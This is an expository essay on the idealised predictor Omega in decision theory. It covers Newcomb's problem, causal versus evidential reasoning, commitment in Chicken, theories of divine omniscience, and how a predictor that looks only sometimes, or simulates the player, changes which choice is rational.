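# Omega as a perfect predictor: does it choose when to read minds, or does it always know?

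## Who is Omega, and what does it do?

Omega is an imaginary being that appears in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses. Its one essential power is to predict people's choices without error. In a typical story, Omega predicts what an ordinary person, the player, will choose, sets out money or another prize based on that prediction, and then lets the player decide. Philosophers use these stories because rules of choice that agree in almost all everyday situations recommend different choices when someone has already acted on a prediction of the decision.

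The best-known of these stories is Newcomb's problem. The player faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Omega has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. By the time she chooses, Omega has gone and the contents will not change.

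William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Both boxes were opaque in Nozick's version, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). The clear box was added later, which makes the story easier to tell without changing its structure.

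Martin Gardner then brought the problem to a wide public in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and so many readers wrote in that Nozick agreed to go through the letters. Nozick's report fills most of Gardner's 1974 column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Thirteen writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed some way to cheat. Isaac Asimov favoured taking both boxes as a gesture in support of free will, though he fully expected it to cost him a million dollars.

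### One box or two

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This table has different implications under two theories of rational choice. In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich describes the issue between them as whether people should act only for the sake of what they might cause, or whether it is enough that an act is associated with something desirable.

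Causal decision theory is the view that an act should be judged only by what it causes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, an outcome's probability must depend on the act causally and not merely as evidence. The player's choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so the probability *p* that the million is there is the same whatever she chooses. One-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better for every value of *p*.

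According to evidential decision theory, she should pick the act that would be the best news to learn she had performed. Her choice is excellent evidence about what Omega predicted. If Omega never errs, she gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and $1,000 by two-boxing. Even if Omega is right only 90 percent of the time, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff, which Schmidtz and Wright calculate as $900,000, compared with $101,000 for two-boxing. The expected payoffs become equal only when Omega's accuracy falls to 50.05 percent.

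Causal theorists reply that such evidence is a poor guide to action when the act does not influence the thing it is evidence for. *Newcomb's problem*, a lecture from the University of Notre Dame, gives the example of a person who fears having a disease that nearly always causes weight loss. Eating a lot would make the person gain weight, which would seem like good news, but it would do nothing about the disease. One-boxers answer that they are the ones who leave with the million. Two-boxers respond that Omega has chosen to reward an irrational disposition, and that by the time of the choice it is too late to acquire one.

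### What Omega is like

Nozick called his predictor "the Being". The name Omega comes from online discussion, where the usual reference is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. In that post, Omega is a superintelligence from another galaxy that comes to Earth, sets two boxes in front of a person and flies away. Its predictions have been right in all 100 games observed so far. Readers of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and decision-making, have since used Omega in many other puzzles.

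Writers differ somewhat on how accurate Omega is. Nozick asked only that the player have enormous confidence in the predictor, and according to the LessWrong entry on Omega, some writers make it perfect and others almost perfect. The perfect version is more useful for questions about foreknowledge because the player has no chance of proving the prediction wrong.

Omega also tells the truth. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) shows why a puzzle might need this. Omega announces that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin came up tails, and that it would now like $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have paid $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average. A sensible person would normally doubt this story, so Nesov stipulates that Omega is "absolutely honest and trustworthy,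 no word-twisting", and the player only has to decide whether to pay. The puzzle also requires more predictive power than Newcomb's problem seems to. If the coin comes up heads, Omega has to know what the player would have done on tails, which it could not learn by seeing the actual future.

Omega is neither malicious nor kind to the player. An early version of the same entry, preserved in the edit history on the Alignment Forum, likened the more powerful Omegas to the God of traditional theism, but without any particular moral qualities. Yudkowsky's Omega doesn't even care how the player reasons, and pays anyone it expects to take one box. Because Omega is accurate, honest and indifferent, the player can take the rules exactly as she hears them.

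The stories rarely specify how or when Omega predicts. Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains before making each prediction, and added in parentheses that it might be God. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) offered readers a choice of a genie, a superior intelligence from another planet, a supercomputer that can scan minds, or God, as if the choice didn't matter. The LessWrong entry compares Omega to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the position and motion of every particle and calculates the future from them. An early version of the entry mentions a simpler method for when the player is a computer program, in which Omega reads the program's code and the input it is about to receive.

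The post *Omega lies* notes that if Omega predicts by simulating a copy of the player, it tells the copy something false: that the prediction has already been made, when it is still in progress. One commenter dismissed this as a quibble because whether Omega simulates anyone is not part of the problem. Another pointed out that Omega may not need a simulation, since a programmer can often predict what a piece of code will produce without running it.

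For some people, though, the method of prediction does affect the choice. Several of Gardner's correspondents said that their decision would depend on whether the prediction came before or after they had begun to think about the problem. The Notre Dame lecture concludes that one-boxing would clearly be correct if the predictor waited for the choice and then changed the past to suit it, because the choice would then cause the million to be there. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no influence on the contents, and one box if they could not rule that influence out. So even in Newcomb's problem, a careful causal reasoner's choice can depend on unstated details of how Omega works.

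### A game with something at stake for both sides

Newcomb's problem describes the player's interests in detail but leaves Omega's almost entirely unspecified. Omega follows a fixed rule for filling the boxes, and we aren't told what it stands to gain or lose. The problem is therefore poorly suited to asking whether foreknowledge benefits the one who has it. That question requires a game in which both sides have something to lose, such as Chicken.

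Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 for the embarrassment and the other gets 1 for the glory. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −10. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff for the driver whose moves label the rows.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
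|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Go straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's *best response* is the move that gives her the highest payoff, given what the other driver does. If the other driver swerves, her best response is to go straight, since 1 is better than 0. If the other driver goes straight, her best response is to swerve, since −1 is much better than −10.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. Martin (2015), in course notes that use these same payoffs, calls the two drivers Ruth and Charlie. If Ruth goes straight and Charlie swerves, the pair is an equilibrium, because Ruth's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if she swerved instead, and Charlie's would drop from −1 to −10 if he went straight. By the same reasoning, it is also an equilibrium for Charlie to go straight and Ruth to swerve. The other two pairs are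 not equilibria. If both swerve, either driver would gain by going straight, and if both go straight, either would gain 9 points by swerving.

There is one more equilibrium, and it involves chance. A *mixed strategy* is a choice among moves at random, with set probabilities. Suppose Charlie goes straight with probability *q*. Ruth's expected payoffs are then:

- if she swerves: (1 − *q*) × 0 + *q* × (−1) = −*q*
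- if she goes straight: (1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−10) = 1 − 11*q*

These are equal when 10*q* = 1, so *q* = 0.1. If Charlie is less likely than that to go straight, Ruth should go straight, and if he is more likely to, she should swerve. At exactly 0.1, both moves give her the same expected payoff, so any mixture of them is a best response, including going straight with probability 0.1. If she does that, Charlie has no reason to change either. Each driver then expects −0.1. In a hundred such games, they would both swerve about 81 times, each would win about 9, and they would crash about once. The wins and humiliations cancel, so the crash accounts for the whole loss.

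Chicken has three equilibria, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one two drivers will reach. Ruth can settle the matter by *commitment*, which means fixing her move, or her rule for moving, so that she will not revise it later. Suppose she locks her steering wheel in the straight-ahead position while Charlie is watching. He can no longer influence what she does, so his best response is to swerve, which gives her 1 and him −1. In a game with commitment, the *leader* is the side whose move is fixed first, and the *follower* is the side that responds. The leader has the advantage in Chicken. Both drivers could expect −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium, so Ruth's commitment makes her better off and Charlie worse off.

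Robert Heppe, one of Gardner's correspondents, wrote that Newcomb's problem "is isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly", meaning that the two situations have the same structure. On that reading, the player effectively moves first, even though Omega fills the boxes before she chooses. Nozick was not persuaded. He thought that anyone who proposes such a parallel should explain why the original case seems so much harder than the one in which the human openly moves first. There is wider agreement about a player who can commit herself in advance. Yudkowsky reports that even causal decision theorists would have her commit to taking one box, provided she does so before Omega examines her, because her commitment would then be a cause of the million being there.

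The proviso assumes that an examination takes place at some moment, and that it could have gone differently or not happened. This fits Nozick's graduate student, who could choose not to use the instruments, but not a God who knows every choice without having to find it out. Such a God might therefore be unable to avoid being the follower in a game of Chicken. Both figures have served as Omega since the 1970s, and most versions of Newcomb's problem give no reason to prefer one to the other. The question is whether Omega has to look, which means using its predictive power on someone, whether by reading their mind, simulating them or any other means.

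## How does being able to know differ from always knowing?

Philosophers of religion have debated a similar question about God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the usual definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Some writers add that it must also recognise every falsehood as false, but this is already covered, because it is true of any false proposition that it is false. If there are truths about what people will choose, an omniscient being knows them and could fill Omega's role without error.

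However, the definition leaves open what it takes to know something. A sleeping person still knows her own name, although she isn't thinking about it. Perhaps a being could count as knowing every choice without having thought about any of them.

### Three ways of knowing

Hunt (1995), in *Dispositional Omniscience*, distinguishes three ways in which a person can be related to a truth, using the sum 7 + 4 = 11. John may be thinking about the sum at this moment. He may be thinking about something else but have the answer in his memory. Or a brain injury may have left him unable to add, while he carries a calculator everywhere and would use it if he ever wondered. More exactly:

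- *Occurrent knowledge*: the knower is consciously thinking that the proposition is true.
- *Dispositional knowledge*: she isn't thinking about it, but some inner state of hers represents it, and because of that state she would think of it in the right circumstances.
- *Merely available knowledge*: she has no such inner state, but she has the power to bring about circumstances in which she would come to believe the proposition, and she would realise this if she considered the matter.

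Hunt uses "dispositional" more broadly, to include knowledge that is merely available. He admits that people wouldn't usually call this knowledge. For example, someone who owns an encyclopaedia doesn't know everything in it just because they own it.

### Is the power as good as the knowledge?

Hunt (2013), in *God's Extended Mind*, calls a being "omni-knowledgeable" if it can know anything it wants to, whenever it wants to. He asks why this should be less impressive than omniscience. Nobody expects an omnipotent God to be doing everything that God could do, so why expect God to always know everything that God could know? A God who did everything might leave people no freedom, but many philosophers argue the same of a God who foreknew everything, so concern for freedom is no reason to treat knowing and doing differently.

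The obvious objection is that an unused power to know isn't knowledge. Knowing something requires believing it, and a being that has never considered a question seems to have no belief about the answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote that a believed proposition must be "somehow lodged in the mind", in memory if not in consciousness. Hunt turns this into his Location Condition, which requires that when the thought comes to mind, it comes from a representation already inside the thinker, such as a memory, rather than from an outside source, such as a page in an encyclopaedia.

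Hunt replies with ordinary cases in which people seem to know things that they have not stored. Jane has no memory that today is Friday, but if she considered what day it was, she would work it out from what she did yesterday and this morning. Hunt argues that if Jane doesn't know that it is Friday, people seldom know what day it is. Basil is lost in thought on his usual Sunday walk when a passer-by asks whether he knows the way to a certain park. He says "Certainly" before he has noticed where he is, then looks around and gives directions. Hunt also borrows an example from David Chalmers and Andy Clark about Otto, who has a severe memory disorder and writes down what he will need in a notebook that he always carries. Chalmers and Clark count the contents of the notebook among Otto's beliefs.

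According to Hunt, *secure access* is what matters in such cases, meaning the ability to get the answer at will, without much risk of frustration or delay. Jane would lack it if she had to ask her friend Sam, who might be out or might not know the day himself. An omni-knowledgeable God would have the most secure access possible, because considering a question would be enough to know the answer.

Hunt also argues that God might satisfy the Location Condition. Descartes held that the conscious mind is not in space but that its memories are stored in the brain. On that view, a memory belongs to a mind because the mind has sufficiently intimate access to it. In traditional theology, God has direct access to everything, with no intervening causes. The world would then store God's knowledge as the brain stores a person's memories. If Jones is mowing his lawn, the mowing itself would serve as God's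 record of it.

Hughes (1997), in *Belief, Foreknowledge, and Theological Fatalism*, had already attacked an earlier version of the argument from secure access. He holds that people believe something only if they have at some point understood it and assented to it. Suppose a woman murdered her first husband, and her present husband has all the facts he needs to infer this quickly but has never put them together. Hughes thinks it makes no sense to say that the husband already believes his wife is a murderer, because he is only disposed to believe it. If easily inferred conclusions counted as beliefs, so would whatever followed from them, and everyone might have infinitely many beliefs. By Hughes's standard, Jane acquires a new belief when she works out that it is Friday. Hughes did not answer the argument that the world is God's memory, which Hunt had only hinted at by that point, but he allowed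 that it might undermine his case.

The murder example is difficult for Hunt because the husband's access to the truth is about as secure as Jane's, yet it seems plain that he doesn't believe it. Hunt says that secure access and belief are both matters of degree, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

The traditional view is that God has all knowledge in mind at once. Thomas Aquinas wrote that God "sees all things together and not successively". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* also favours occurrent knowledge, arguing that dispositional beliefs suit limited minds but would be a deficiency in a perfect one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that a mind powerful enough to know everything could have knowledge it wasn't aware of.

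Hunt answers that people prefer to have knowledge in mind because their access to other knowledge is unreliable. They fall asleep, lose their glasses or mislay the volume they need. None of this could happen to an all-powerful, everlasting being, and Hunt wonders whether such a being would be any better off with its mind "perpetually cluttered with unused information". Some philosophers go further and define omniscience as an unsurpassable power to know, whether or not the being uses it. This appeals to some Christians because it would allow Jesus to have been omniscient while growing in knowledge.

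Much of this dispute doesn't matter for Omega, which doesn't have to be the greatest conceivable being, and neither does the question of whether an unused power counts as knowledge. Hughes and Hunt agree that an omni-knowledgeable being has no conscious belief about the answer to a question until it considers the question. An Omega that hadn't yet considered what someone will choose couldn't act on a belief about it.

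### A stored prediction and an unused power

Dispositional and merely available knowledge are easy to confuse, since in both cases the knower isn't thinking about the answer. Hunt separates them with an example. Jones comes home and doesn't see a note on which someone has written that the lawn needs mowing, so the thought never occurs to him. But the note's wording and Jones's ability to read English already settle what he would have thought if he had seen it, and nothing that happens later can change that. A memory that nobody is attending to is like the unread note.

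The difference is relevant to the debate about foreknowledge and freedom. In an influential argument from 1965, Nelson Pike supposed that eighty years ago God believed that Jones would mow his lawn tomorrow. That belief is now part of the past, which nobody can change. God cannot be mistaken, so the belief guarantees the mowing, and it seems to follow that Jones cannot avoid it. Hunt concludes that the argument works about as well if God's belief was only stored, because the stored record would also have existed eighty years ago, with its content already settled.

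If God could have found out whether Jones would mow but never did, the past contains no belief or record about the mowing. It contains only a God who would have been right if he had checked. That is true whether or not Jones mows, so it cannot force him to do either.

The same contrast applies to prediction. Imagine one Omega that has predicted the choice of everyone on Earth and filed the results in sealed envelopes, and another that owns a brain scanner but hasn't switched it on. Either could correctly report what the player will choose almost at once. But the first Omega already has an envelope with her name on it, which it might open by accident or someone might steal and show to her. The second has made no prediction for anyone to find. An optional predictor that hasn't looked is like the Omega with the scanner, so its ignorance is stronger than merely not thinking about something.

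### Two meanings of "perfect predictor"

Omniscience is also different from infallibility. An infallible being cannot hold a false belief, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it might still fail to believe every truth. The phrase "perfect predictor" has a similar ambiguity. It can mean either of these:

- Whenever Omega predicts, it is right.
- Omega has a correct prediction about everyone.

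An Omega that has examined ten people and predicted all ten correctly may be perfect in the sense of never making mistakes, but it has no prediction about anyone else. Never making mistakes is a weak requirement by itself, because a stone meets it by never predicting anything. An optional predictor must therefore also be able to examine anyone it chooses. An always-knowing predictor necessarily has a correct prediction about everyone.

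We can't tell from Omega's track record whether it always knows what people will choose or knows only when it chooses to read their minds. Yudkowsky's Omega was right in all 100 observed games, but those games involved only the people it had chosen to visit. To find out more, we would have to know how it predicts.

Simulation supports the claim that Omega is right whenever it predicts. Omega makes a copy of the player, offers it the boxes and watches what it does. If the copy is exact, and the player's choice follows from her state and surroundings by fixed rules, the two must choose alike. But Omega has no prediction about a person until it has simulated her, so it could have a prediction about everyone only by simulating everyone.

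**Judging character** doesn't strictly support either claim. If a player takes both boxes in 99 cases out of 100, a good judge of character will always predict two-boxing and will be wrong when she acts out of character. A closer examination of her brain might find the causes of that lapse beforehand. But if the lapse came from a random event after the examination, no study of her character could have revealed it. People also tend to form impressions of others without choosing to, so a judge of character might be unable to avoid having a prediction about everyone it met, and still be wrong about some of them.

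**Direct foreknowledge** most naturally supports the claim that Omega has a prediction about everyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several accounts of how God might have it. Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the early sixth century, thought that God exists outside time and sees the past, present and future as if they were all happening now. On another account, God deduces the future from a plan for the world that cannot fail. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, held that God knows what each free creature would do in any circumstances, and deduces what they will do from this knowledge and the decision about which circumstances to create. None of these accounts involves a separate act of looking at each person. Still, foreknowledge doesn't have to be automatic. Hunt's omni-knowledgeable God could find out about one future event and leave the rest unexamined.

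Boethius's kind of vision would be enough for Omega in Newcomb's problem, but not obviously in counterfactual mugging, where Omega may need to know what the player would choose in a situation the player never faces. Molina's account of God's knowledge would cover that choice too.

Another difficulty for Boethius's account is that God can see the world only if there is a world to see, so the vision seems to come too late to help God decide what to create. An Omega with the same kind of vision would have a smaller version of this problem. If it saw the whole future, it would see whether the opaque box was full or empty, and it is not obvious what would be left for it to decide.

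### Can a being decide what it already foresees?

Someone who is certain that she won't be at Sunday's concert, perhaps because the organisers have cancelled it, can hardly deliberate about whether to go. A being that knew the whole future would be in that position about everything it was ever going to do. Descartes was content to say that God doesn't deliberate. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan made a stronger claim, which is that an omniscient being could not act intentionally at all. Hunt (1992), in *Omniprescient Agency*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

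1. To be an agent, a being must at some time acquire an intention to do something.
2. It can acquire the intention only if it regards the act as still open.
3. It can regard the act as open only if it doesn't know whether it will do it.
4. Therefore every agent is ignorant of something, and an omniscient being cannot be an agent.

The argument has some appeal. Forming an intention seems unnecessary if the act is going to happen anyway, and pointless if it isn't.

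Hunt denies that intentions have to be acquired. When a man takes an umbrella on his way out, his act is intentional because it depends on things like his belief that it is raining and his wish to stay dry. It would not be intentional if he were acting under hypnosis, or if the handle had caught in his pocket. Whether the act is intentional doesn't depend on when the intention began. William Alston had suggested that God's intentions could depend on God's knowledge without having to be formed, just as one quantity in a physical system depends on another at the same instant.

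Kapitan argued in 1994 that intending settles the mind, which is only possible if the mind was unsettled before. Hunt (1996), in *The Compatibility of Omniscience and Intentional Action*, replies that this confuses intending with deciding. In his example, he decided two hours ago to phone his mother that evening. He still intends to phone her, but he is no longer settling anything. In principle, a being could always have had its intentions.

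This reply preserves intentional action, but a being whose intentions had no beginning never makes up its mind, if that means going from undecided to decided. This may not matter much in a game, since Omega's move could still depend on what it foresees the player doing.

Hunt also denies that an act can seem open to someone only if she doesn't know whether she will do it. It is a fallacy to infer that an act is unavoidable merely because it will happen. He compares this to an argument people reportedly made during the bombing of London in 1940, that there is no point in taking precautions because a bomb either will kill you or won't. He then retells a story of Goldman's in which a man finds a book that has correctly predicted his life so far, and reads that he will kill himself in five years. The man comes to believe the prediction, but his life is going well and he has no intention of fulfilling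 it. He forms the intention only after his circumstances get much worse. If the story is coherent, a person can know what he will decide before he decides it.

Kapitan's later version of the argument is stronger. If God has always known what God will do, then that knowledge is a fact about the past, and nobody can change the past. Hunt improves the argument by replacing "knew" with "believed". Whether a past belief was knowledge may depend on later events, just as later events determine whether the schnapps someone drank on 1 May 1994 was his last. The belief itself looks like a settled fact, and if God cannot be wrong, it guarantees the act. Hunt calls this a considerable advance but points out that it ties Kapitan's case to the unresolved debate about foreknowledge and freedom. The argument is in effect Pike's with God in place of Jones, and a good answer to one should also answer the other.

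Hieronymi (2026) reaches a conclusion close to Hunt's in *Prediction and Decision* by considering human decisions. She distinguishes what is certain from what a person cannot influence. For example, someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 percent chance of developing a fatal illness, and nothing she does will change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but it would be unreasonable for her to try to decide it.

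A person can also be certain of what she will decide before she has decided. Suppose a woman's closest friend tells her that she will decide to adopt a child, and she trusts the friend's judgement completely. She is now sure that she will adopt, but she hasn't made the decision because she doesn't yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. Her certainty doesn't prevent her from thinking it through. As she comes round to the idea, she becomes more impressed by how well her friend knows her. Although the adoption is certain, it still depends on her decision.

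Hieronymi's explanation is that predicting and deciding answer different questions. Evidence bears on whether the woman will adopt, while reasons for adopting bear on whether to adopt, so no amount of evidence constitutes a decision. A problem arises only when the answers differ, as when someone foresees that she will break a resolution she thinks she ought to keep. A perfectly rational Omega should not have this problem, because it would only foresee itself doing what it had most reason to do, even if it disliked the result.

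Hunt and Hieronymi together make a good case that foreseeing an act doesn't rule out deciding to do it. On their view, though, the foresight doesn't replace the decision. If Omega foresees that it will fill the box, it still needs some other reason to fill it.

A predictor that can choose when to know can plan without foreseeing its own acts. In *Dispositional Omniscience*, Hunt describes how a God with an unused power to know could do this in three stages. God first decides what to do if various conditions hold, which doesn't require knowing whether they do. God then finds out which conditions hold, and finally draws the practical conclusion. Newcomb's Omega could work the same way. It resolves to fill the opaque box for a one-boxer and leave it empty for a two-boxer, then looks at the player and acts accordingly.

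Hunt argues that when a being uses its power to know, the old problems return only for the acts it looks at. This answers the objection that the power is worthless because using it brings the problems back. The being can look where the knowledge is worth having despite those problems and refrain elsewhere, although choosing what to leave unseen may itself take some foresight. A being that always knows has no such choice. Omega can avoid learning its own move before making it by looking no further ahead than the player's choice. If it looked as far as the moment when she opens the opaque box, it would see whether the box was full.

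## Does Newcomb's problem require Omega to look every time?

In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, Omega has nothing to decide, because it looks at every player and follows a fixed rule. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, spells out the conditions more fully than most writers do. He specifies that the players want only money, but not what the predictor wants. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, treat the problem as a game between two players but use only the chooser's payoffs.

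An optional predictor that looks at every player predicts each of them correctly, as does an always-knowing predictor. Both follow the same rule, so the players fare the same with either. To behave differently, an optional predictor would need a reason not to look. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) provides one by studying games in which one side has its own payoffs and simulating the other side reduces them. Newcomb's Omega gains and loses nothing whatever it does, but if it had a stake in the player's choice, it would be in a kind of trust game.

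We can still change the story so that Omega sometimes doesn't look. An evidential decision theorist would take only one box as long as Omega looks at more than one player in a thousand.

### Looking only sometimes

Suppose Omega looks at the player with probability *p*, whatever she is going to choose. If it looks, it follows the usual rule. If it doesn't, it fills the opaque box with a fixed probability *f*, again whatever she is going to choose. The player knows these odds but not whether Omega looked. By the evidential method, her expected payoffs are:

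- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × *f* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *p*) × *f* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The term containing *f* cancels between the two lines because one-boxers and two-boxers benefit equally from Omega's generosity to people it hasn't looked at. One-boxing is better when *p* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when *p* is above 0.001. This threshold is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Some writers make the large prize only ten times the small one, and then Omega would have to look more than a tenth of the time for one-boxing to be better.

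If Omega looks with probability *p* and otherwise tosses a fair coin, it is right every time it looks and half the time when it doesn't. Its overall accuracy is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)/2, or (1 + *p*)/2. At *p* = 0.001 this is 50.05 percent, the accuracy at which one-boxing and two-boxing have equal evidential expected value with the standard prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000.

| Chance that Omega looks | Accuracy | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
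|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.2 | 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5 | 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The case of 75 percent accuracy comes from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). The predictor in that paper tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the player. If it doesn't run the simulation, it decides at random whether to fill the box. Nozick presumed that at 60 percent accuracy everyone would take both boxes. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take only one.

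Even a perfect record wouldn't show that Omega always looks. If Yudkowsky's Omega had looked at each of its 100 players with probability 0.99 and tossed a coin for the rest, it would still have had about a 61 percent chance of being right every time.

Wolpert and Benford report that Newcomb himself did not insist on perfect prediction, and they argue that accuracy is irrelevant to the paradox. In their analysis, one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. One-boxers assume that Omega controls how closely its prediction follows the choice, while two-boxers assume that the player can choose independently of the prediction. These assumptions conflict even if Omega is often wrong. But an Omega that looks only sometimes combines the two games, since its prediction follows the choice when it looks and is unrelated to the choice when it doesn't. How often Omega looks then matters to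 anyone who reasons evidentially, because it determines which choice has the higher expected payoff.

None of this affects the causal decision theorist, who takes both boxes whether Omega looked or tossed a coin.

The evidential threshold does depend on Omega filling unexamined boxes independently of the choice. Neal describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which this assumption fails. The predictor studies a sample of people from the player's city without ever looking at her, works out which choice is more common there, and fills the opaque box for everyone or for no one. Suppose the player knows that 80 percent of people in Toronto make the same choice, but not which choice. If she considers herself a typical Torontonian, her choice is probably the majority's. If she then decides to take one box, she should be 80 percent confident that it is full. Under evidential decision theory, she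 should therefore take one box even though *p* is zero.

Neal thinks this is a mistake, and his case is easier to see in the impersonal version. Everyone in the city has the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers can't claim here that their policy makes them richer than their neighbours.

### Choosing whom to look at

Omega might also be more likely to look at some people than at others. Let *a* be the chance that it looks at someone who will take one box, and *b* the chance that it looks at someone who will take both. The expected payoffs become:

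- one-boxing: [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*] × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *b*) × *f* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is better when (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b* is above 0.001. This expression averages the two chances of looking, weighted by what Omega does with unexamined boxes.

If Omega fills every unexamined box, *f* is 1 and only *b* matters. Examining a one-boxer changes nothing, because her box would have been full anyway, but a two-boxer's box is left empty if Omega examines her. If Omega leaves every unexamined box empty, *f* is 0 and only *a* matters, because the only boxes Omega fills are those of the one-boxers it examines.

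The same pattern of looking can therefore lead to opposite advice. An Omega might look at every two-boxer and at no one-boxers. If it fills the opaque box whenever it doesn't look, everyone gets what they would have got in the standard story. If it leaves the box empty instead, nobody gets the million, and even an evidential theorist should take both boxes.

Selective looking can also make Omega much more accurate about one group than the other. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 how to handle unequal accuracies in a related problem, and Neal applies the same rule to Newcomb's. Under this rule, the evidential theorist should take one box if the average of the two accuracies is above 50.05 percent, which is equivalent to the condition above. Neal's example is a predictor that is right about 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. Omega would have this record if it looked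 at a tenth of all players and filled one in nine of the other players' boxes.

One-boxing is then worth $200,000 and two-boxing $101,000. But the one-boxer must give up a visible $1,000 for a box that is 80 percent likely to be empty, and Neal wonders whether supposed evidential theorists would really do it. They have a consistent reason to, since one-boxing raises the probability of getting $1,000,000 from 10 to 20 percent.

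An optional predictor cannot pick out two-boxers by their choices before it has looked at them, so it must rely on visible signs, such as a person's job. But if the player knows which signs Omega uses, her choice may stop being evidence about the box. Neal makes a similar point about a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Likewise, if the player is a plumber and knows that Omega looks only at philosophers, the chance that it has looked at her is zero. The player should use values of *a* and *b* that take account of everything she knows about herself.

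An Omega that always knows could produce the same odds by ignoring some of its predictions. For example, it could toss a coin for nine players in ten, even though it knew what all ten would choose. The players could not tell this Omega from one that had looked at only one of them. The odds of each payout are therefore the same in both cases, as long as Omega has nothing to gain by using what it knows.

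### Could the player be the simulation?

The causal theorist's case for two-boxing is less secure if Omega looks by running a simulation. The simulated player has the same thoughts as the real one and seems to see the same boxes. If a player cannot tell whether she is the real one or the simulation, her choice may determine whether Omega fills the box.

Aaronson put this argument forward in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) contains the same argument, which Neal had first written up about twenty years earlier in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson writes that it is the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him, because a copy's decision affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

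Suppose Omega always simulates the player once, and she thinks she is equally likely to be the copy or the original. If she is the copy, taking one box causes the original to get $1,000,000 more. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. The average gain is $499,500, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box. As Neal points out, the copy doesn't have to be accurate, because its choice determines whether the box is filled even if the original chooses differently.

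More generally, let *c* be the probability she assigns to being the copy. One-boxing is better when *c* × $1,000,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, or when *c* is above 1/1001.

If Omega simulates her only with probability *p*, she has to work out *c* from *p*. The two main ways to do this correspond to rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking before the second. "Thirders" say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings would follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and has learned nothing new.

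**Weighting by expected number** is the thirder's method. There is always one original and, on average, *p* copies, so the probability of being the copy is *p*/(1 + *p*), and the odds of being the copy rather than the original are *p* to 1. The causal theorist should take one box when *p* is above 0.001, the same threshold as for the evidential theorist.

A player who uses the halfer's method gives probability *p* to Omega having simulated her and divides it equally between being the copy and being the original. Her probability of being the copy is therefore *p*/2, which exceeds 1/1001 when *p* is above 2/1001, or about 0.002.

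In Cooper and colleagues' example, where *p* is 1/2, the probability of being the copy is 1/3 by the first method and 1/4 by the second, and both are far above what one-boxing requires. The methods give different advice only in a narrow range. If *p* is 0.0015, for example, a causal theorist who weights by expected number will take one box, while one who splits the chance equally will take both and receive $500 less on average.

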